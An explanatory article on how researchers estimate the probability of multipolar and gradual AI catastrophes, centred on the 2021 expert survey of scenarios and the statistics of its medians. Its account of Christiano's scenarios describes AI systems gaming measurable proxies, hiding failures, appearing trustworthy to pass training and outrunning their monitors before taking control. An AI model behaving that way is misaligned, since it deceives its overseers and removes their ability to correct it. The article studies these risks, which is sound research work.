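# Probability estimates for multipolar and gradual AI catastrophes

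## What multipolar and gradual failure mean, and what a probability of them refers to

Researchers who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to disaster often express this risk as one number, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe this century. That number covers very different events. In the best-known one, a single very capable AI system seizes control of the world. In others, many AI systems, companies and governments interact badly while none of them is in charge, or people gradually lose their influence over years. A few surveys and researchers have divided the overall risk among such scenarios. The main sources are a 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, which used two scenarios explained below, and breakdowns by the researchers Paul Christiano (2023) and Andrew Critch (2024). Expert panels asked related questions in 2025 and 2026. These sources use similar words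 for different events, and their percentages are estimates of different things.

### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss includes futures in which people are alive, perhaps even comfortable, but can no longer decide anything important. In a 2022 lecture on AI risk, Joe Carlsmith described existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and everything the human species might do with it.

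Probability estimates depend partly on a judgement about how much people must lose before the loss counts as drastic. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe. A profile of the same problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, lists the objection that a future run by AI systems might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. Two people can therefore expect the same future and report different probabilities of catastrophe.

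The remaining terms describe how a catastrophe comes about.

- **AI takeover** is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world.
- **Multipolar failure** is a catastrophe that many AI systems or actors produce by interacting, with no single one in control. "Unipolar" is the word for the case with one dominant system or actor.
- **Gradual failure** is a catastrophe that builds up over years through many small losses of human influence, with no single decisive event. Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis of Kulveit and co-authors, is one version, in which AI replaces human labour and judgement step by step.
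- **Structural risk** is risk that comes from incentives and competition between actors, and needs neither malice in one actor nor a fault in one system.

These categories overlap. An AI takeover can be multipolar, gradual, both or neither, and a multipolar failure need not be a takeover at all.

### How many systems, how fast, and whether anyone means it

How many AI systems are involved in a catastrophe and how quickly it happens are separate questions, though discussions of AI risk tend to pair "many systems" with "slow" and "one system" with "sudden". Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, separates them with a grid that crosses slow and fast AI development with one and many superpowers. His shortest story for the fast, multipolar cell is a "flash war". Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons,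 and each sets its system to answer a perceived attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions and starts a war that nobody wanted, which kills everyone and leaves no AI system governing anything. Keeping people in the loop does not prevent the war if they have public orders to retaliate and the faulty system misinforms them.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined the reverse combination, gradual change that ends with one system in charge. In his "soft takeoff", AI transforms the world roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. One project keeps a technological lead until it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate the world completely. He reasoned that a 30-year lead was plausibly enough during the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough at the faster pace. If AI systems have already taken over the project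 from within, an AI system gains the advantage.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) describes a mistake Kokotajlo found in his own earlier argument. If each project discovers new ideas at a rate proportional to the ideas it already has, and keeps them all secret, the leader's surplus of ideas grows, but a follower two years behind remains two years behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public discoveries, both projects accelerate together and the follower needs less and less time to find the ideas it lacks, so the lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up. This weakens the case for expecting the scenario, but Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain the advantage.

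"Gradual" also doesn't mean "slow". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress in a model by the researcher Tom Davidson to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In that model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. The pace of technical progress doesn't determine how quickly people lose control, which could happen in a week even if capabilities had grown steadily for a decade.

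Whether anyone intends the result is another separate question, and the answer can differ between people and AI systems. A terrorist who uses AI to build a weapon intends harm, but the AI system may intend nothing. In a takeover by deceptive AI systems, the systems intend harm and the people involved may not. In the flash war, neither people nor AI systems intend the outcome.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents considers only the last step in the causal chain. One example they give is the fatal Uber self-driving car crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off because an overcautious car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles. Replacing one engineer would not have removed that competitive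 pressure. They compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

Critch calls the general pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest carry on, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competition between companies works similarly in his slow stories. He tells one of them in two versions, with managers automated before engineers in the first and after them in the second, and humanity dies out in both. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI system would not stop such a process.

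Structural risk is therefore poorly suited to a percentage estimate. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. They point out that, on that reading, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. One can define a category of risks in which incentives matter especially, but its boundaries will be vague. The flash war, for example, is both an accident, because of the malfunction, and structural, because of the policy of deterring threats with threats. A share for "multipolar failure" is better defined, though someone must still decide whether many AI systems acting as one coalition count as many or as one.

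### "What failure looks like", parts 1 and 2

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two scenarios that have become standard items in later estimates. He wrote it because he thought an AI catastrophe would probably not look like a single malicious system taking its makers by surprise.

Part 1 is about proxy-driven failure, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals in place of what people care about. In its opening example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whatever works, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't do this, because success can't be measured quickly. Machine learning searches through huge numbers of strategies for ones that do well on a measurable target, so it strengthens the first kind of effort far more than the second.

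Institutions then hand work to AI systems, using measurable proxies for the institutions' goals, such as profit for value to customers and reported crime for actual crime. The proxies work for a while, but under strong enough optimisation they diverge from the real goals, and the easiest way to lower reported crime becomes suppressing complaints and hiding failures. People notice and patch the measures. But as the system grows more complex, patching becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people automate that too, with measurable targets of its own. In the end, millions of optimising systems together resist large-scale reform.

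People don't simply stop, because states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Informed observers also disagree about whether anything is wrong, since for some time people really are getting richer. Delegation becomes hard to undo as well. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees. Once people have delegated their work to a collective far more powerful than themselves, almost everyone doing anything in the world, in a loose sense of "everyone", opposes a rollback. In Part 1, people may never reach a consensus that a failure has occurred. In Christiano's phrase, humanity goes "out with a whimper", and human values survive as one weak force among many.

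Part 2 concerns influence-seeking systems. Training produces enormous numbers of candidate policies (rules by which an AI system chooses its actions) and keeps those that score well. If a policy aims to gain influence and understands the world well enough to see that scoring well is how to get it, it will score as well as a policy that has the intended goal, and training cannot distinguish them. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. One reason for worry is that a wide range of goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies policies gradually, and might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to score well as a way of gaining influence. He found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every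 time, even against a determined effort to prevent it.

Once influence-seeking systems are in use, rewarding the ones that seem trustworthy only makes seeming trustworthy the best strategy. Monitoring works as long as the monitor can outthink the system it watches, but when people have to automate the monitor, the same problem arises inside it. Early on, the influence-seeking systems are useful and look harmless. Some fail visibly, but if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as a warning. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and the systems then lose their incentive to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some systems to fail, which worsens the shock and causes more to fail. Unlike after an ordinary breakdown, people are left facing powerful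 influence-seeking systems that they cannot remove. In a bloodless variant, military leaders issue an order one day and find that it has no effect.

Part 1 is multipolar and gradual. Part 2 is also multipolar and has a long build-up, but its main version ends abruptly, so classifying it as "gradual failure" would be a mistake. The two parts also overlap. Christiano wrote that the world of part 2 still has the problems of part 1, that there is no clean line between a broken proxy and a system that never pursued the proxy, and that part 1 can rapidly turn into part 2. Assigning each part its own probability therefore requires a rule for histories that contain both. Both stories also depend on fairly broad deployment of AI. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected the same basic problems to occur inside one AI laboratory, and the result to look more like the single-system picture he set out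 to replace.

### Three kinds of number

Probabilities for these scenarios can't be calculated from the frequency of past AI catastrophes, so a percentage expresses somebody's degree of belief. That belief can be about any of three things.

An *unconditional probability* is the chance that a scenario happens at all. A *conditional share* is the chance that a given scenario was the one that happened, supposing that an AI catastrophe has occurred. Write C for "an existential catastrophe from AI occurs" and S for "it occurs by way of this scenario". Then

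**P(S) = P(C) × P(S | C)**

or in words, unconditional probability equals overall probability of catastrophe times conditional share. Take an invented researcher who puts the overall probability at 20% and gives proxy-driven failure a share of 15%. Her unconditional probability for proxy-driven failure is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3%. A colleague who gives it a share of 60% sounds far more worried about it, but if his overall probability is 2%, his answer comes to 1.2%.

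The conversion works only if both factors come from the same person and use the same definition of catastrophe and the same time horizon. A scenario's share can also rise while its probability stays the same. Suppose new safety methods halve the first researcher's probability for all the other scenarios, from 17% to 8.5%, and leave proxy-driven failure at 3%. Her overall probability falls to 11.5%, and the share of proxy-driven failure rises from 15% to about 26%.

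The third kind of number is the *probability of harm above a threshold within a fixed period*: say, a 30% chance that AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage before 2035. No multiplication turns this into either of the others, because the event is different. The world can suffer a trillion dollars of damage and recover. It can also go a long way down the path of part 1 while incomes rise and no damage threshold is crossed. With H for the harm, the connection is

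**P(S) = P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)**

and a forecast of H supplies neither P(S | H) nor P(S | not H). If those are 5% and 1%, a 30% chance of the harm goes with a 2.2% chance of the scenario. If they are 40% and 10%, the same forecast goes with 19%.

Lengthening the period does not help either. A constant 5% chance per decade gives about a 40% chance over ten decades (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), but that is still a probability of the threshold harm, and a constant rate is the wrong assumption for a process that builds on itself. A gradual failure could contribute almost nothing to a forecast for 2035 and still account for much of the risk afterward.

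## The 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports the conditional probabilities that 75 researchers gave for AI catastrophe scenarios. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran the survey in August 2020 and published it in June 2021, because they could no longer tell which scenarios experts found most plausible. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the original scenarios, but other writers had since criticised them and proposed alternatives. Most of the alternatives existed only as blog posts, which were less detailed than a book and had not been peer reviewed. Working out a scenario in detail takes a long time, so Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted to know which ones were worth developing. They also wanted to make the full range of expert views public, since leading researchers influence what the rest of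 the field believes.

### Who answered

The questionnaire went to 135 people, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56%. The recipients were either independent researchers or staff at organisations including AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Mila, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Open Philanthropy and the Partnership on AI.

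Most of the researchers surveyed had already decided that AI could be dangerous enough to work on. Scott Alexander, who discussed the survey in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), contrasted it with two earlier, broader surveys of AI experts, one of 550 people and one of 1,634. People who dismiss the subject may not return such a questionnaire, so the earlier results could overstate concern. Clarke and his co-authors, however, chose a worried population from the start. This selection matters less for conditional shares than for an overall probability, since someone can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still have a view on how it would happen. But sceptics, of whom the survey included few, might also divide the probability among the scenarios differently.

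### The question and its six options

The authors asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios. They chose these five because they had featured most in earlier discussions.

- **"Superintelligence":** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of complete world domination, and the future then contains very little of what people value.
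- **Part 2 of "What failure looks like":** Training accidentally produces multiple AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, which ends in human extinction or in people losing all their influence for good.
- **Part 1 of "What failure looks like":** AI systems pursue easily measured goals in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future. This excludes cases in which "Superintelligence" or part 2 also occurs.
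- **War:** A war between humans, made worse by developments in AI, causes the catastrophe. Without those developments there would have been no catastrophe, but its immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.
- **Misuse:** One or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. This excludes misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI.

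The sixth option, "other scenarios", was a catch-all option for everything else.

The survey's "Superintelligence" scenario takes its name from Bostrom's book, which describes many scenarios. The authors used the name for the one they thought most readers remembered, but later concluded that this was probably a mistake.

Christiano's essay does not say how to classify a history that contains both parts, but under the survey's exclusion in part 1, every such history counts towards part 2. The share for part 1 therefore covers only proxy-driven failure that never ends in a takeover by influence-seeking systems, and leaves out other histories in which proxy-driven failure plays a large role. Part 2 also requires the loss of *all* influence (or extinction), while part 1 requires the loss of *some*, so respondents had to decide how much loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

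The line between war and misuse is less clear. If two countries would have gone to war anyway, and AI-enabled weapons turned that war into an existential catastrophe, the case fits the description of war. Read literally, the description of misuse also covers it, because it excludes only wars that AI brought about. Critch's flash war seems to fit neither description. Its immediate cause is a malfunction rather than a deliberate human action, so a respondent who wanted to count it would probably have had to use "other scenarios".

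Respondents were also asked not to estimate the probability of any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This presumably removed some uninformed guesses, but the medians for different scenarios may come from different groups of people, and the published summary doesn't give the number of answers for each scenario. When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke reported only weak correlations between some pairs of scenarios. He added that the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger ones.

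Respondents picked their probabilities from a list instead of typing them in. Clarke gives two reasons in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021): people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to state them directly, and sliding scales distort answers because people like to move the slider away from its starting position. He and his colleagues tested drafts in about ten calls, each with a tester who filled in the survey while thinking aloud. Testers were good at finding flaws but not at fixing them. They disagreed about whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive, and several times one tester proposed a change that the next proposed reversing.

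### What counted as "due to AI"

One of the survey's authors later gave its full definitions in a comment on Rob Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), which reports a separate survey of a similar population. The survey used Bostrom's definition of "existential catastrophe", which is close to the one given earlier but covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. It counted an existential catastrophe as *due to AI* if humanity could have prevented it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included cases where AI directly causes the catastrophe, cases where AI is a risk factor without which it would not have happened, and cases where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

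The survey's definition of an existential catastrophe "due to AI" covers some catastrophes in which AI plays no part. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a commenter gave the example of a nuclear war that causes an existential catastrophe in 2050, when nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks). If an aligned system would have prevented the war, then humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by developing AI differently, so the catastrophe counts as "due to AI". Daniel Filan, who had answered the survey, remembered being unsure whether to include such catastrophes.

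The authors replied that they had meant to include them and should have made this clear in the instructions. Schuett called the criticism justified. His best guess was that most participants had not thought of such cases and that the results were not meaningfully distorted, though he acknowledged that Filan's comment was evidence against this. Another commenter objected to combining the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, since the remedies are opposite. The authors answered that humanity could avoid both kinds of catastrophe by making different decisions about AI, and that they had asked what goes wrong, not what to do about it.

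That answer is reasonable for a question about total risk but works less well for the shares, because none of the five scenarios covers a catastrophe that an unbuilt AI system would have prevented. A respondent who included these cases had to put them under "other scenarios", which lowered every other share. For example, a hypothetical respondent might give a 10% chance to catastrophes in which AI plays an active part, including 2% for part 1, so her share for part 1 is 20%. If she adds 5% for catastrophes that better AI would have prevented, her total rises to 15% and her share for part 1 drops to about 13%, although she has not changed her mind about proxy-driven failure. The published figures don't show how many respondents did this.

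### The shares

The averages for the named scenarios were close together. Clarke and colleagues reported the following:

| | Each of the five named scenarios | "Other scenarios" |
|---|---|---|
| Median share | 10–12.5% | 20% |
| Mean share | 15–18% | 25% |

Most respondents considered some scenarios clearly more likely than others. At least one scenario received a share of 10% or less from 96% of respondents, while 89% gave at least two scenarios 10% or less and 64% gave at least three. Using a cut-off of 5%, the figures are 77% for at least one scenario and 51% for at least two. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The averages are similar because respondents' firm but differing opinions roughly cancel out.

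The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, was between 15 and 31 percentage points wide depending on the option. For "Superintelligence" it ran from 5% to 20%. The mean absolute deviation, the average distance of an answer from the mean, was 13 points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 points across all six options. If respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of one option, the deviation would have been about 28 points. The actual disagreement was roughly a third to two thirds of that.

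Respondents had little confidence in their estimates. On a scale from 0 (answers selected randomly) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die), their median certainty was 2. This is a reason not to read anything into the difference between, say, 10% and 12.5%. It also makes the wide spread of estimates less surprising, because guesses tend to vary.

"Other scenarios" received the largest share on average. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. The authors took this as a reason to look for further scenarios. They also argued that the five named scenarios deserved more even attention, since "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the others and its average share was no higher. Almost all the other named scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

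Respondents were still concerned about AI systems taking control. The median respondent's combined share for "Superintelligence" and the two parts of "What failure looks like" was 50%. However, 69% of respondents reported lowering their estimate for "Superintelligence", the single-system scenario, since their first year in the field. The authors cautioned that these respondents had not necessarily come to doubt a fast takeoff, and may have raised their estimates for other catastrophes that would happen first. The published summary also doesn't make clear whether respondents were thinking of a share or an unconditional probability. If they were thinking of a share, it could have fallen simply because they had heard of more ways for things to go wrong.

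### How likely respondents thought a catastrophe was

The authors also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The published summary omitted these results, but the same author gave them in a comment under Bensinger's results. The mean was 23% and the median 10% for a catastrophe at any time, and 12% and 5% for one within the next 50 years. Alexander, who had seen the full paper, added that individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%. The authors also asked for the probability if people associated with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality did no more work on AI safety and governance, and Alexander gave the median as about 25%.

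Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had asked 44 people a narrower question, which covered the risk from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended but left out deliberate misuse. Their estimates were higher than the answers to the broader question, with a mean of about 40% and a median of 30%. Since a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it, this suggests that the two samples held different views.

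Differences in who replied explain part of the gap. Among respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, against 1 of 43 in the other, and the MIRI staff in his sample gave a mean of 80%. MIRI staff can't explain all of it, since his respondents from the other named organisations still gave a mean of about 28% and a median of 26%. Bensinger included OpenAI and DeepMind, which the other survey left out. The author who commented also suggested random noise, differences in wording, and the possibility that some of Bensinger's respondents had followed a forum discussion in which he argued for high risk.

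Bensinger proposed that the list of answer options was another cause. For overall probability, Clarke and his colleagues had offered 33 options, starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger thought that so many finely spaced options at the low end would signal to respondents that low answers were normal, and that listing the low numbers first mattered less. One person who had apparently taken the survey remembered feeling uneasy about answering 65% when they expected other reputable people to say 10%. They worried that their answer would make the community look weird, but gave it anyway.

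The two surveys covered overlapping organisations within about a year of each other, but their medians differ by a factor of three, in the opposite direction from the one the wording would predict. The shares for individual scenarios could be just as sensitive to the sample and the list of answers, but they come from only one of the surveys, so they can't be checked against a second set.

### Scott Alexander's reading

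Alexander concluded that no single scenario came out clearly ahead. He also reported a pattern from the full paper's graphs, which is missing from the public version. People in government and policy work worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried somewhat more about the failure to solve hard optimisation problems. He put the difference at about 10% versus 15%, but warned that the graphs were hard to read. If the pattern is real, people may choose the field that deals with what already worries them, or they may come to worry about what they study. In either case, the averages depend partly on how many people from each field the authors invited.

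He was surprised that the shares for war and misuse were no higher than the rest. Even if every speculative claim about superintelligence were correct, he reasoned, people could destroy themselves with more ordinary uses of AI before it arrived. The authors offered a similar explanation for the fall in confidence in "Superintelligence".

The data don't fully support his conclusion that even people who work on aligning AI mostly put the chance that unaligned AI will result in human extinction at around 10%. That figure came from a question that also covered wars between humans, deliberate misuse, and futures in which humanity survives but wastes its potential. The median probability of extinction caused by unaligned AI was probably lower, although respondents weren't asked for it.

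### What the authors published, and what they held back

The June 2021 post gives an abbreviated version of the results. The authors released it with a copy of the questionnaire and a separate document on the survey's limitations, including the overlap between scenarios and the lack of preregistration (a public commitment, made before collecting data, to particular hypotheses and methods of analysis). They said they might publish the full results later, and in the meantime offered them to anyone who wrote to explain why the results would be useful. The full paper was still not public when Alexander discussed it, and it does not seem to have appeared since. The individual answers are also unavailable, because the authors had promised participants that only the three of them would see the raw data. Clarke later found this frustrating when they wanted help with the analysis.

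His retrospective, *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, is in some ways the harshest assessment of the survey. Most of the questions asked for exact probabilities, and he came to think that their concepts were too vague for that. Respondents could interpret "existential catastrophe" or a scenario description differently, and so answer different questions without the authors noticing. He doubted that sharper wording would have helped, because the field had no breakdown of the possibilities that most participants would have accepted. He would have asked more open questions, and wished he had seriously considered interviews, which would have let him check what respondents meant. This problem was evident in the part of the survey that divided arguments for working on AI risk into "general" and "specific" ones, where some respondents rejected or misunderstood the division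 and no clear conclusion about motives was possible.

Clarke also admitted that he had mostly hoped interesting findings would emerge from staring at the results. A first write-up drew feedback that its conclusions were flawed, and he thought the authors had been somewhat lucky to find clear patterns in the end. He said the missing preregistration matters only for conclusions that go beyond reporting the estimates. It therefore doesn't affect the medians and the spread, but it gives more reason to doubt the comparison between policy and technical people, which was one of many the authors could have made.

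In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riche, tried to use the shares to set priorities. He matched each scenario to a field of work and calculated that improving cooperation would be only about half as important as the hard part of AI alignment. Clarke replied under the original post that the survey could not support this, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks at once. Better cooperation, for instance, might make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Riche agreed that his model needed more precision but did not accept that the overlap was serious. He saw little overlap between the three scenarios about misaligned AI systems and those about war and misuse. That seems right, but most of the overlap is within those two groups, and anyone who wants a separate number for proxy-driven failure has to divide up the misalignment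 group.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. When another reader asked in 2022 about similar work, Clarke pointed to surveys of AI researchers in general, which measure how likely respondents think very bad outcomes are but don't cover in any detail how those outcomes would come about. The shares therefore reflect what respondents thought in August 2020, before Critch had published his account of multipolar failure and more than four years before Kulveit and co-authors described gradual disempowerment.

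## What the survey's averages imply, and how its list of options shaped them

The six median shares that Clarke and colleagues published add up to between 70% and 82.5%, not 100%, with five named scenarios at 10–12.5% each and "other scenarios" at 20%. For the three scenarios involving misaligned AI systems ("Superintelligence" and the two parts of "What failure looks like"), the median combined share was 50%, but the separate medians sum to only 30–37.5%.

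Both discrepancies come from the way medians work, not from errors. They matter because people reuse the medians one at a time. Soon after the survey appeared, for example, a reader who kept a public database of existential risk estimates added all six medians to it as separate entries.

### Why the medians don't add up

Three invented respondents are enough to reproduce the problem.

| | "Superintelligence" | Part 2 | Part 1 | Total |
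|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Second respondent | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Third respondent | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Mean | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |

All three people think there is a 50% chance that one of these scenarios was responsible, yet the medians for each scenario sum to 15%. A median is the middle answer, so it doesn't depend on how far the highest answer lies above it. Each person's total includes that person's high answer, so the median of the totals can be much larger than the sum of the medians.

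The real answers were lopsided in the same way. The mean for each named scenario (15–18%) was higher than its median, which happens when a minority of respondents give very large shares.

Means can be added across scenarios, and those of the three misalignment scenarios sum to 45–54%, in line with the median total of 50%. All six means should sum to 100% if everyone answered for every option and each person's answers summed to 100%. But even if one named scenario had a mean of 18% and the other four had means of only 15%, the total with "other scenarios" would be 103%. Rounding could just about explain the excess. Another possible cause is the one-hour rule, which let respondents skip some scenarios.

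Rescaling the medians to sum to 100% would give each named scenario between 12.5% and about 17%, and "other scenarios" between 24% and 29%. These figures are close to the means, but they don't reflect what a typical respondent believed.

### Agreement and disagreement can have the same average

Suppose six people answer the survey, and each gives 70% to a different option and 6% to each of the other five. Every option then has a median of 6% and a mean of (70 + 5 × 6) / 6 ≈ 16.7%. One of the six answers for each option is 53.3 points from the mean and the other five are 10.7 points from it, so the mean absolute deviation is about 18 points.

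Now suppose that six other people each divide their probability evenly. Every mean is again 16.7%, so the means alone can't distinguish the two panels, but the deviation is now zero. In the first panel, at most one person's favourite scenario can happen, and its members could compare arguments to try to find out whose, while nobody in the second panel has a favourite.

If each of the six people gives a share of *t* percent to a different favourite and splits the remainder evenly, the mean absolute deviation is

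**(t − 16.7) / 3**

With *t* = 100 this gives about 28 points, the benchmark Clarke and his co-authors offered for completely polarised camps. The deviations in their data, 9 to 18 points, correspond to favourites with shares of about 44% to 71%, and the 13 points for "Superintelligence" correspond to about 56%. In a panel with favourites at 56%, every median is about 9% and every mean is 16.7%, fairly close to the survey's results for the named scenarios.

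The toy panel resembles the survey only partly, because real respondents differed more gradually and many presumably had no single favourite. For any one option, five of the six people in the panel give the same low answer, so the middle half of the answers are identical. In the survey, the middle half for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%.

### The pull towards an even split

Dividing 100% equally among six options also gives 16.7%. A respondent with no opinion could give each option that share, which would put 50% on any three of them. The means for the five named scenarios lie on either side of 16.7%, and the median total for the three misalignment scenarios is exactly 50%. The list of options may therefore have produced part of the result.

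Psychologists call this effect partition dependence, meaning that people's probability estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories. Fox and Clemen (2005) demonstrated it in five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They suggested that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know about the differences between events. The bias appeared for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis were still susceptible.

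Older experiments examined how people treat possibilities that a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. Their trees had four to eight branches, such as "battery charge insufficient", "fuel system defective" and "all other problems".

In one comparison, experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each of seven branches of a fault tree. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches. They should have put all the cars with the missing faults under "all other problems", but they in effect put only half of them there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. People who weren't mechanics did considerably worse.

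Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Adding detail to a tree had only small effects. The survey split "What failure looks like" into two options, so the result about divided branches applies to it fairly directly.

Why people give too little to the catch-all branch is less certain. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

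- **Availability:** the causes on the list come to mind more easily than the ones left off it.
- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to.
- **Credibility:** people trust that whoever drew the tree included the important branches.

Availability, ambiguity and the wish to give the answer a questioner seems to want could all have affected the AI survey. Most of the scenarios respondents had in mind under "other scenarios" had no public write-up, the line between war and misuse was unclear, and respondents may have assumed that the survey listed the most important scenarios. But Fox and Clemen concluded that these causes could not fully account for partition dependence. Starting from equal probabilities would still pull the estimates for different scenarios closer together, even if the list were perfectly clear.

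*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports an experiment in which people with more domain knowledge were more accurate and less biased by missing branches, but still didn't adjust for them fully. AI researchers know far more about AI than the public does, but nobody has been able to learn from a series of AI catastrophes the way mechanics learn why cars fail by repairing them.

### How strong the pull is

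A simple model helps to put a size on the effect. Suppose that a person's answer is a weighted average of an even split over *n* options and what the person would otherwise believe:

**answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief**

If *w* is 0, the list has no influence, and if *w* is 1, the person divides 100% equally among the options. Real judgements needn't follow this formula, but it allows a rough comparison between experiments.

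In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four studies from Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) with 603 Americans recruited online. These studies changed the wording of a question rather than a written list of options. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, so an even split gives 50%. Asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday describes the same event but suggests seven possibilities, so an even split gives 14%.

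Dividing the difference between the mean answers by the difference between the two even splits gives an estimate of *w*. The last column below shows this estimate, which does not come from Ding and Feldman.

| Subject of the question | Even split suggested by each wording | Mean answers | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (one day of seven) | 50% and 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Sports | 50% and 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.08 |
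| Business | 50% and 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.04 |
| Weather (five days of seven) | 50% and 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.47 |
| A job offer | 50% and 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.31 |

The job question most resembles the AI survey because participants had some relevant information, an excerpt from the candidate's letter of recommendation. The wording still moved the average by about 12 points. For business, Ding and Feldman found no reliable difference. They also found none in a study where people chose between a safe payment and a bet, although the original study had reported one (23% against 11% taking the bet). They called the replication mostly successful, though the effects were generally smaller than in 2003. Partition dependence therefore seems to be real, but it did not appear in every test and is often modest.

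Asking more people does not remove the effect, because everyone who sees the same list is pulled in the same direction. It appears even in prediction markets, where traders have money at stake and prices can be read as probabilities. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment with contracts on the temperature in Münster, Germany. The average price was 0.354 for a temperature of 20 to 23.9 °C and 0.496 for anything above that, a total of 0.85. When a single contract covered both ranges, its price was 0.707. Splitting contracts in this way raised the combined price by an average of 0.267 for finance events, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

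### Whether the list shaped the survey

The respondents divided their probability unevenly. An even split would have put every scenario above 10%, but 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Anyone in that 64% whose answers summed to 100% had at least 70% left for the other three options.

Under the model, this sets a rough limit on *w*. With six options, a person can't give any option less than *w*/6, because the even split alone contributes that much. 77% of respondents gave some scenario 5% or less, so their *w* was at most 0.3. For the remaining 23%, the published figures allow a higher value.

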